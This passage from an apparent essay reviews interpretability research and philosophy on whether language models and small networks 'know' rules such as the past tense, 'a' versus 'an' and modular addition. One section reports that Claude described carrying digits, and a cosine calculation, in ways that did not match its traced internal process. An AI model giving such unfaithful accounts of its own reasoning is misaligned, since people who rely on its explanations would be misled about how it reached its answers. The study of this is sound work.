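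The verb prompts had the form "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". Merullo and colleagues took the vector that a feed-forward network added while the model was forming one such past tense. They then gave the model a meaningless string of words, repeated so that a certain verb was the obvious next word. Nothing in the string suggested the past tense. While the model processed the string, they replaced the outputs of its last few feed-forward networks with the vector. They did the same with vectors for naming a capital city and for capitalising a word.

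| Vector inserted | How often the intended word came out on top |
|---|---|
| capitalise the word | 53.5% |
| name the capital city | 21.3% |
| form the past tense | 7.8% |

The 7.8 percent for the past tense is low, but the vector raised the correct form's average rank from about seventh to third for regular verbs, and from about sixth to third for irregular ones. Merullo and colleagues inferred that the model encodes the relation between the tenses similarly for both types of verb.

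A little algebra shows how one vector can serve both "walk" and "sing". Suppose that x is the running vector, o the inserted vector and e the vector that the model uses to score a particular token. If we ignore any later processing, the token's new score is

e · (x + o) = e · x + e · o

The last term doesn't depend on the verb. Suppose the inserted vector adds 5 points to every past tense and nothing to other words. If "walk" has 10 points, "walked" 7 and "sang" 2, the new scores are 10, 12 and 7, so "walked" scores highest. If "sing" has 10 points, "sang" 7 and "walked" 2, then "sang" scores highest. The vector only raises the scores of past tenses, while the older term, e · x, links each verb to its own form.

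On this reading, one mechanism serves both regular and irregular verbs, but it carries the instruction "past tense" rather than "add *-ed*". The choice of verbs supports this. Merullo and colleagues left out every verb whose present and past begin with the same token, which excludes any verb the model would write as a stem followed by "ed". Invented verbs like "rick" would often be excluded too. The remaining regular verbs were therefore mostly ones whose complete past tense the model could retrieve from its vocabulary.

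Another of their experiments connects the mechanism with memory. They removed 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and asked it for the colour of an object. Its accuracy fell by 17 points when it only had to copy the colour word from the prompt, and by 73 points, to 1 percent, when it had to supply a capitalised version that was not in the prompt. Copying a stem, which the rule of adding *-ed* requires, may therefore depend on quite different parts of a model from those that hold the past-tense vector.

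The study supports tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but the knowledge is of how to mark tense in general, and the support is weak. The past-tense vector had less effect in GPT-J, a larger model. When GPT2-Medium formed noun plurals, which are as regular as past tenses, the stem rose first only sometimes.

### One map from stem to past tense

Adding the same vector to every verb is about the simplest operation possible. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a richer one in GPT-J. If s is the verb's vector partway through the model, they approximated the vector from which the model reads off its answer as

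answer ≈ βWs + b

Here W is a table of weights, b is a constant vector, and β is a number that corrects for W being too small. The researchers obtained W by measuring how slight changes in s affected the final vector inside GPT-J and averaging the results for eight verbs, rather than by training W to give the right answers.

They then tested the map on other verbs by measuring its faithfulness, which is how often it gives the same answer as the full model. To test causality, they ran the map backwards to calculate a change to one verb's vector that should make GPT-J give another verb's past tense, and then made that change. In one case, GPT-J completed "What is the past tense of close? It is" with "walked". They ran the same tests on 46 other relations.

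| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| verb to past tense | 95% | 97% |
| country to capital city | 88% | 99% |
| word to first letter | 58% | 91% |
| company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

The list had 76 verbs, and the test covered the 61 or so that GPT-J inflected correctly. Hernandez and colleagues don't give separate figures for regular and irregular verbs. But the map's output differed from the model's on only about three verbs, so it must have matched on most of the irregular ones too, unless the list contained very few.

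A single map need not be a single rule. One table of weights, like those Meng and colleagues edited, can hold hundreds of unrelated pairs if their keys have little in common. Estimating the map from only eight verbs does not exclude this, because in a linear memory a slight change in s has the same effect for every verb. Measurements on eight verbs therefore reveal the whole table, including its entries for all the others. All 76 verbs were in GPT-J's training data, so an invented verb would be a better test.

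The map also describes only part of the process. It worked best when it started from the verb's vector after layer 11. For all types of relation, it did much worse when it started from the embedding, before any layer had processed the word. The early layers might therefore retrieve the past tense and store it in the vector, and the map might only pass it on. The result supports a causal common factor in the later layers, since the same computation produces nearly all the answers, but it is equally consistent with a list of verbs and a rule.

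*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests why such vectors are hard to interpret. It points out that a model's vector for "boat" has to encode much more than the word's meaning, including that it begins with *b* and looks like "coat". Word arithmetic worked better within the part of the vector that carries meaning, and a different part was better for tasks such as finding a word's first letter. Forming the past tense involves both, because it changes the verb's meaning and depends on the stem's form. This might be one reason the past-tense vector in GPT2-Medium so rarely brought the right form to the top.

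### "A" or "an"

To find out whether a model uses a rule or a list, an experimenter needs words that cannot be on any list. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, made such words by writing new vectors directly into language models. They studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a neighbouring sound, as the three pronunciations of *-ed* do. Spelling can mislead here, as in "an hour" and "a university".

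They used small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, with one to three billion weights. For each model, they first looked for a direction in embedding space that separates words that take "a" from words that take "an". They fitted it to about 9,000 tokens whose spelling gives the right answer, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on the exceptions. The direction classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma, so it did not just track the first letter.

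Next, they removed this direction from every embedding and searched for another that could replace it. On ordinary words, no replacement they tried did better than chance. In Llama, the replacement still sorted 73 percent of the exceptions correctly, but that is only 30 words.

For their version of the wug test, Kim and Lee generated 500 random vectors that resembled the embeddings of real words. From each vector they removed its component along the direction d, and then put back a chosen amount α:

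z(α) = z̃ + αd

Here z̃ is the vector without that component. By varying α in 30 steps, they made sets of invented tokens that differed only in that component. They put each token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", which gives no clue to the English article, and had the models translate it into English. As α rose from a value typical of words like "banana" to one typical of words like "apple", all three models moved from a strong preference for "a" to a weaker preference for "an".

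A model writes the article before the noun, so it must somehow anticipate the noun. Kim and Lee trained a simple map to predict the word after the article from the model's internal state just before the article. In the late layers, the word that followed was among the map's top five predictions about 90 percent of the time. They then translated the direction d into a direction in that internal state and changed the state along it. At the most effective layer, this flipped 84 to 90 percent of the models' choices between "a" and "an".

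This is much better evidence of a causal common factor than the past-tense studies provide. A single number affects the article for thousands of words, including "hour" and "university", and it also works for tokens the model has never processed. Kim and Lee tested models for Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, and found similar directions for choices that depend on a neighbouring sound. The Korean example is the closest to the English past tense, because the ending that marks an object takes one form after a consonant and another after a vowel.

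It is less clear that the direction represents sound. Kim and Lee labeled words by the article that usually precedes them in Wikipedia, not by recordings or a pronouncing dictionary. The direction may therefore represent "takes *an*", which a model could learn separately for each word from the many phrases like "an hour" in its training text. One of their results fits this reading. When they asked the models whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, changing α had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answer. Kim and Lee take this to show that models use different information to choose an article than to answer questions about pronunciation.

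In either case, the models assign a word to a class, perhaps from memory, and then use the class to choose the article, treating every word in the class alike. The second step comes close to an operation on a variable, but it only selects one of two fixed words, whereas adding *-ed* also requires copying the stem. Because the invented tokens were designed to resemble real ones, they do not test whether the operation works outside the space of the training examples, where Marcus's networks failed. Kim and Lee use "rule-like" only for the models' behaviour and do not claim to have found a symbolic rule.

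### Endings in a network that hears speech

Text does not show the sounds that the regular endings depend on. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, avoided this problem by studying Wav2Vec2, a transformer trained on 960 hours of recorded English without transcriptions. They also trained a simple filter, which they call a word probe, to keep only the parts of the network's activity that help tell spoken words apart.

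They examined the *-s* ending of plural nouns and of verbs like "runs". Like *-ed*, this ending has three pronunciations. They subtracted the vector for a spoken "shirt" from the one for "shirts", added the difference to the vector for "cheese" and looked for the nearest recorded words. The table gives the correct word's average rank among 334,008 recordings. A perfect score is zero, and guessing would give about 94,000. "False friends" are pairs like "though" and "those", in which the second word seems to be the first with an ending added but isn't.

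| Type of word | Wav2Vec2 | With the word probe |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 6.7 | 1 |
| false friends of plurals | 76 | 8.4 |
| verbs in *-s* | 37 | 7.9 |
| false friends of verbs | 66 | 8.7 |

With the word probe, the analogies also worked well between nouns and verbs. For example, applying the difference between "daughter" and "daughters" to "own" gave "owns". Whether the ending was an *s* or a *z* had little effect.

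Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the vectors record only an *s* sound at the end of a word, using 35 sets of words like "bay", "bays" and "base". "Lips" and "base" both end in an *s* sound, but "bays" ends in a *z* sound because English requires one when the ending follows a vowel. Adding the difference between "lip" and "lips" to "bay" gave a vector closer to "bays" than to "base". For most of the sets, the vector was closer every time to the word that follows the English pattern.

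For *-s*, the vectors from the word probe fit a single ending with a general adjustment for voicing much better than a separate rule for each pronunciation. But they follow a pattern of sounds, whatever its source, rather than a rule of grammar, since "beside" and "besides" are related in them almost like a noun and its plural.

So far this is only a pattern in the network's activity. Gauthier and colleagues did not change anything inside the network to see what would happen, so they have not shown that it uses the pattern to recognise words. The study therefore cannot establish tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. It also did not cover irregular plurals such as "mice", or the past tense.

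### Addition on a circle

Rules are hard to look for in inflection because linguists disagree about what they are, whereas the rules of addition are not in dispute. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives each number from 0 to 112 as a separate token without digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 17 comes after 16.

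There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. It answered almost all the others correctly only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

By examining the trained weights, they worked out how the network adds. It places the numbers around five circles. On circle k, the number n lies k × n / 113 of a turn from the starting point, and the network used circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It represents each position by the cosine and sine of the angle. With w = 2πk / 113, the procedure is:

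1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the two numbers a and b.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine for the total:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Score each possible answer c by how close it is to the total on the circle:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. Add up the scores from the five circles and choose the highest.

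Take 80 + 50. The total is 130, so the answer should be 17. On circle 14, the number 80 lies 1,120/113 of a turn from the start, which is nine full turns and 103/113 of another. The number 50 lies at 22/113. Together they make 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113, and 17 also lies at 12/113. In cosines and sines, step 2 gives

cos(w(a + b)) = 0.8494 × 0.3406 + 0.5278 × 0.9402 ≈ 0.786

sin(w(a + b)) = −0.5278 × 0.3406 + 0.8494 × 0.9402 ≈ 0.619

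These are the cosine and sine for 17, so its score in step 3 is 1, the highest possible. But one circle is not enough. The number 9 lies right next to 17 on circle 14, at 13/113, and scores almost as high. The other circles separate them:

| Circle | Score for 17 | Score for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| total | 5 | 1.395 |

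(The real network gives some circles more weight than others.)

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account. The formula in step 3, summed over the five circles, explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. The network's error fell when they kept only the parts of the scores that belong to these circles. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

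The network therefore meets Davies's condition about as well as any system could. The same few factors contribute to all 12,769 sums, and removing those factors ruins every sum. The network also has a built-in rule in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, though the operation is not the one people learn. No step adds 80 and 50 to make 130 or subtracts 113, since the total goes round the circle. However, the network can add only numbers it has learned to place on the circles, so it would fail on a number that never occurred in training, as Marcus's network failed on the final 1.

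The training of this network also illustrates Evans's point that the same behaviour can have different causes. At first the network stored the training sums like a list. Between about rounds 1,400 and 9,400, it kept answering the training sums correctly and new sums poorly. But the later in this period Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles, the worse its answers to the training sums became. The network was gradually replacing the list with the circles. It began to do well on new sums only after this period, as it removed what remained of the list.

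### The same sums by another route

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network can do the same task in another way. For addition modulo 59, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, giving the two numbers fixed weights regardless of their values. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary one added the angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a procedure Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the one with constant attention used a different procedure they call the Pizza.

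The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 11 and 2 add up to 1, and so do 10 and 3, and 6 and 7. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one straight line through the centre, and every other total has its own line. To add two numbers, the network only has to identify the line their midpoint is on, without multiplying, which is difficult for a network with constant attention.

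The method has a weakness. The midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the clock is the centre, where all the lines cross, so 1 + 7 looks the same as 2 + 8. This weakness shows up in the scores that the two procedures give to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of a circle. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of the sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4 percent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

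Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the procedures apart by checking whether a network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers. When they isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The evidence here clearly favours the Pizza procedure, although Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can pass the same causal test.

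Both networks know modular addition in the tacit sense, and both have a built-in operation that covers every pair of numbers they were trained to place. Saying only that they "know the rule" leaves out which procedure each one uses, and therefore which sums it would get wrong if damaged. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others that did not arrange the numbers in circles at all. Small changes to a network's design could switch it from one procedure to another.

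Later work has looked for something that these solutions share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm at a more abstract level. This need not conflict with the findings of Zhong and colleagues, because two procedures can differ in their steps and still be versions of the same general method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why training leads to circles, using networks with two layers and no attention. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network come to dominate because their random starting weights happened to suit the task.

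### A collection of partial rules

These small networks did only modular addition, and their training pushed them towards a compact solution. A language model learns arithmetic from text, along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues investigated how such a model does arithmetic and found neither a general procedure for addition nor a list of memorised sums.

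Instead they found many units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No unit can solve a sum alone. When a model adds 47 and 25, for example, one unit might raise the scores of answers between 65 and 79, and another might raise the scores of answers that end in 2. Only 72 meets both conditions. Researchers at Anthropic later found that one of their Claude models similarly combines the rough size of the answer with its exact last digit.

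A system like this can conform to the rule of addition over a wide range of numbers, but it does not have the rule as an operation on variables. Its tacit knowledge consists of many narrow rules, each with its own cause. In this respect it resembles the learner that Pinker and Prince sketched for the past tense. We should expect damage to one part of it to affect some sums and not others. If an experimenter removed the units that promote answers ending in 2, the model might fail on 47 + 25 and still get 47 + 26 right. Removing the circles from the network that Nanda and colleagues trained would damage both kinds of sum.

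## Stating a rule, using it, and the word "know"

A current language model can state that regular English verbs take *-ed* in the past tense, and it can also produce "walked". The 1986 network could produce "walked" but could not produce statements about verbs. A language model may not use the rule it states when it inflects a verb, because it could have learned the statement from grammar books in its training text and the verb forms from ordinary prose. A model trained only on ordinary prose could learn to inflect verbs without learning to state the rule.

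The rule that English speakers state also differs slightly from the one they use. Most would say "add *-ed*", which is a rule of spelling. In speech they choose between three endings, and few people who haven't studied phonetics can explain how.

If a model writes down a rule before inflecting a verb, the rule can affect the result because it is then part of the model's input. Usually, though, the model writes "walked" without mentioning a rule, and this case is harder to settle. The clearest evidence about such cases comes from arithmetic.

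### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single units in such a model are hard to interpret because they take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that are each active in a narrower range of cases. They worked out which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked some of these links by changing the original model's activations.

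They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other deals only with last digits. In it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When they asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features. The explanation is partly right, since the model does seem to have memorised that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, as people do. But the traced pathway uses a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of carrying a 1.

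One of their interventions shows that the last-digit feature affects the model's predictions, but it doesn't test for carrying. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Carrying would also give 1998, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would put the feature for 2 + 1 into the sum 36 + 59. The last digit would become 3 with nothing to carry, so the schoolbook method would give 83, whereas combining the 3 with an unchanged estimate of about 92 would give 93.

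Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model does, so they might have missed a carrying mechanism. But other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by a version of the Clock procedure, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network.

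Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of how it adds differs from the method it uses. The model learns to explain addition from the many explanations people have written. It has to learn to add "in its head" without such help, so training can lead to any method that gives the right answers. The same reasoning would apply to the past tense, where the model can copy the statement of the rule from textbooks but has to learn the inflection from the verbs.

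A model's account of its own steps is sometimes accurate. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But when Claude was given the cosine of a large number to work out, its account included a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. People also misreport their own thinking. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

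### Judging sentences and producing them

Grammar allows a similar comparison between what a model says and what it does. Researchers take two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Mary is sad" and "Mary are sad". They can ask the model which is better, or they can calculate how likely the model is to produce each sentence and check whether

log P(good sentence) > log P(bad sentence)

Hu and Levy (2023) found that the probabilities generally gave better results than the answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, then asked whether the two measure the same knowledge. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, on 1,048 pairs of sentences. All the models did better than chance by both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when judged by their probabilities, and the larger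 ones did better when asked.

Two methods that are usually right will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. Song and colleagues therefore used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which discounts this agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They found a kappa of about 0.25. If each method were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, the two methods would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, agreement rises only to about 86.5 percent.

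Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. They compared nearly identical models, such as versions of one model that started training from different random weights. If a model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match the other model's. They found no such advantage. They conclude that models use real knowledge of grammar to answer questions, but that it is distinct from the knowledge they use to produce sentences.

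Earlier work had suggested that models have some access of this kind. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. The models did this better than other models trained on the same facts about them. But they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their answers, and failed to predict some properties of longer responses. Song and colleagues object that the study did not control for how similar the models were. They acknowledge that their own result is only a failure to find such access, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

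Their conclusion assumes that the probabilities are the true record of what a model knows. The newest study, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), gives a reason to doubt this. Pasternak tested 17 models on emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

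Every model did better than chance when scored by the probabilities it gave the two sentences. When asked to choose between the sentences, the small models did badly, but some larger ones did far better than they had by probabilities. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, chose correctly 95.3 percent of the time. Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise a word unprompted, so the style makes both sentences improbable and obscures the difference in grammar. To test this, he replaced the usual emphasis marks with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to produce. As he had predicted, the scores from probabilities fell more than the scores from choices.

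A sentence's probability therefore reflects what people tend to write as well as what is grammatical. The low agreement that Song and colleagues found might come partly from this, not only from two separate bodies of knowledge. Pasternak prefers to compare the two methods to comprehension and production in people, and thinks researchers need both. Results also depend on how the question is asked. His models did worst when they had to give a yes/no judgment of a single sentence, whereas *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) found that, in a task about reference, most models behaved most like people when asked a yes/no question.

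Unlike these comparisons, Kim and Lee's study of "a" and "an" changed something inside the models. The result was similar, in that the change that shifted the models' choice of article had little consistent effect on their answers about pronunciation.

### Conditions on knowledge

Philosophers traditionally define knowing that something is so as having a justified true belief. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these three conditions are not sufficient, because a justified belief can be true by luck, but many philosophers still regard them as necessary. As Budding notes, critics doubt that tacit knowledge is really knowledge, partly because a speaker may lack the concepts needed to express a rule of syntax. We can test the 1986 network against each requirement.

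Knowing a rule requires the rule to be true. "Regular verbs take *-ed*" is true of English, but a rule that fitted all of the network's output, including errors such as "membled", would be false. The network meets this condition only if we set its errors aside.

On one view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The network was reliable on its training verbs but much less so on new ones. On a stricter view, the believer must have reasons, and the network has none. A four-year-old who says "walked" probably couldn't give a reason either, so on the stricter view many children would lack this knowledge too.

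Believing that verbs take *-ed* in the past tense seems to require some concept of a verb and of the past. The network received only verb stems, so it had no need to distinguish verbs from other words. If Rumelhart and McClelland had given it the sounds of "carrot", it would have processed them as another stem. It also had no information about time. The children in Berko's study could not have defined a verb, but they understood that the man had swung the object yesterday.

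Gareth Evans thought that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects" and work together with other beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse to eat it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies. If she wants to become immune to cyanide and thinks small doses will help, she may take a spoonful a day. A laboratory rat that has learned to avoid the soup does only that, so Evans would deny that it has a belief about poison. Like the rat, the past-tense network does only one thing. It turns stems into past tenses, but it can't use the same weights to recover "walk" from "walked" or to infer that the walking is over.

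### Chomsky's "cognize" and Stich's isolated states

Human speakers fail some of these conditions too. They can't state most of the rules that linguists attribute to them, and many involve concepts they have never heard of. Chomsky thought it mattered little whether this was called knowledge. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) and *Rules and Representations* (1980), he offered the term "cognize" to anyone who disliked "know". In his usage, speakers cognize the facts about English that they know in the ordinary sense, such as the ambiguity of a certain sentence. They also cognize the rules of grammar behind these facts and the innate principles behind the rules, even if they can never become conscious of them.

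The term "cognize" avoids the objections about consciousness and justification, but adopting it doesn't mean that the 1986 network knows grammar. For Chomsky, to cognize a rule is to have it as part of a mental system of rules and representations. Rumelhart and McClelland denied that their network contained such a rule, and they would have denied it even if everyone had said "cognize" instead of "know".

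In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich argued that the states that store grammar differ from ordinary beliefs in more than consciousness, because they are largely cut off from general inference. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that the rule belongs, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the part of your mind that processes language, you will not draw that conclusion, even though the rule may help you understand every sentence you hear. Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief".

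The 1986 network has no general inference, so its weights can't be cut off from it. In Claude, the feature for 6 + 9 helps with plain sums, citations and tables of astronomical measurements. When Claude has to complete (4 + 5) × 3, similar features supply the 9 that it then multiplies by 3. These features are less isolated than the grammar Stich described, but they do the same small job each time, whereas Susie's belief can lead her to do quite different things. Claude also doesn't seem to draw on these features when it explains how it adds.

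The carrying method fits the ordinary idea of knowledge better, because a language model can state it, teach it to a pupil and use it to find a mistake in a written sum. But if the tracing is right, the model did not use it to add 36 and 59.

This is also a problem for a proposal Thomas Nagel made in 1969. He noticed that people who hear a grammatical rule stated accurately often recognise it as one they have been following all along, much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge a hidden motive. He thought this recognition "from the inside" was a good reason to say they already knew the rule. Stich objected in 1971 that many rules are too abstract for speakers to recognise. Claude's explanation suggests a further problem, because a system may sincerely or automatically endorse a familiar rule that it doesn't use. Researchers need independent evidence of what the system uses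 before they can trust its endorsement.

### Knowing how

All of these conditions concern knowing that something is so. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different. Someone who knows how to swim has an ability, and need not believe any propositions that describe their movements. Anthony Kenny and Michael Devitt hold that knowing English is likewise an ability, the ability to speak and understand it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular argument for their view is that knowing a proposition requires understanding the language that expresses it, so understanding a language can't consist in knowing propositions. Anyone who thinks the mind has its own inner code, separate from English, can reject this argument.

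If knowing how to do something is only being able to do it, the past-tense network knows how to form the past tense of most regular verbs. It doesn't need a justification, a concept of a verb or other projects to know how. A pocket calculator would know how to add in the same sense.

Ryle asked for more than correct performance. He pointed out that a clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks without a mistake, but we don't call either of them intelligent. According to him, a skilled person is also ready to notice and correct lapses, and keeps learning from each performance. The network changed its weights after errors during training, but only because a program supplied the correct answers. Once Rumelhart and McClelland had frozen the weights, the network would have kept repeating errors such as "membled".

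Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the distinction between knowing how and knowing that in *Knowing How* (2001). In their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride, and thinking of it in the practical manner of someone who can do it. If they are right, a network that knows how to inflect verbs must know a proposition, so the conditions on truth, justification and concepts apply to it.

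Jerry Fodor had also tied skills to stored information. In 1968 he argued that if the best simulation of a person's behaviour works by following certain steps, the person tacitly knows those steps, because like effects have like causes. Claude's sums show that this inference is risky, since a program that carries would give the same answers, but Claude apparently doesn't carry. If Fodor also required the simulation to match the internal process, researchers would have to discover that process before they could tell which simulation was best, and the simulation would no longer be evidence for it.

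### Disputes about the word and disputes about the network

David Chalmers proposed a test for merely verbal disputes in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. Suppose one person says that the 1986 network knows the past tense, and another denies it because the network has no reasons for its outputs. Without the word "know", both would agree that the network gives the right form for most new regular verbs and can't justify any of its answers. They would disagree only about how to use the word. Much of the dispute over whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge is also only about how to use the word.

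Other disagreements remain even without the word "know". Marcus and McClelland could still disagree about whether speakers apply an operation to the variable "verb stem". Whether Claude carries when it adds is a question about Claude, which experimenters could settle with the right intervention. Whether a model uses the same information to judge a sentence as to produce it is also a question about the model, though Song and Pasternak disagree partly about which of these abilities to count as its knowledge of language.

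Under Evans's condition, experiments can show how many tasks a stored state serves, but we have to choose how many it must serve before we call it a belief. That choice has practical consequences because people use the word to predict what a system will do. If we say that Susie knows the soup is poisoned, we expect her to warn a friend who picks up a spoon, but we don't expect the rat to do so.

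## What a fuller description would contain

If we are told that a network "knows the past-tense rule", we can predict that it will turn "walk" into "walked", and probably "rick" into "ricked", but not much more. The description leaves at least seven questions open, and for each question we can find two systems that fit the description but for which the answers differ.

1. Over what range of inputs does the rule hold? Marcus's trained network and one with copying built into its wiring both copy even binary numbers, but only the wired one reliably copies odd ones such as 1111.
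2. How does reliability vary within that range? On the regular patterns of the rule of 78, the hand-built network gets output 7 wrong about 9 percent of the time on average, but 27 percent of the time for 1-5-7 and hardly ever for 1-4-8. If we removed the exception's weights and reduced the swap's weights from 3 to 2.35, the average would stay the same, but every pattern would have the same error rate.
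3. How does the system store exceptions, and what do they do to regular cases? A program that looks for 1-4-7 on a list and otherwise swaps 7 and 8 gives the same usual outputs as the hand-built network. Deleting 1-4-7 from the list has no effect on 1-5-7. Removing the exception's weights from the network makes 1-5-7 much more reliable.
4. Is the operation general, or tied to particular sounds? One system might have a separate rule for each consonant that can end an English verb, and another a single rule for all voiceless consonants and one for all voiced ones. The two would agree on every English verb that ends in a consonant other than *t* or *d*. Only the system with the broad rules could inflect a verb that ends in the last sound of "Bach".
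5. Which internal parts produce the behaviour, and what happens if we change them? The Clock and Pizza networks both add modulo 59, but when each has only three circles left, only the Clock network still gets every sum right.
6. What other tasks use the same parts? Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 6 and 9, and so can a small network trained only on sums. But Claude also uses its feature for 6 + 9 to predict years in journal citations, while the small network has no other task.
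7. How would further training alter the system? After 2,000 rounds of training, and again after 9,000, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied did well on its training sums and badly on new ones. "It has memorised its sums" would have seemed right both times. But 1,500 more rounds were enough for the later version to learn nearly all the new sums, and not for the earlier one.

Testing ordinary outputs can answer the question about reliability and part of the question about range. The others require someone to look inside the system, change it or train it further. (Whether a system can state the rule or notice its own mistakes is a separate matter, because a system can follow a rule perfectly without doing either.)

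### One network at three levels of detail

The hand-built network for the rule of 78 is small enough to describe completely. The shortest useful description is the rule:

*Repeat the first two units and swap 7 and 8.*

A longer description adds the exception and the error rates:

*Repeat the first two units and swap 7 and 8, but leave 1-4-7 as it is. Output 7 is wrong 27 percent of the time for 1-4-7 and for patterns that combine 7 with either 1 or 4, 5 percent for patterns with neither 1 nor 4, 0.7 percent for patterns that combine 8 with either, and 0.1 percent for 1-4-8.*

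The full description is a table of weights, plus the fact that all thresholds are zero and the temperature is 1. Many other weights into outputs 1 to 6, which copy the first two units, would also work.

| Weight from | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 | to 7 | to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
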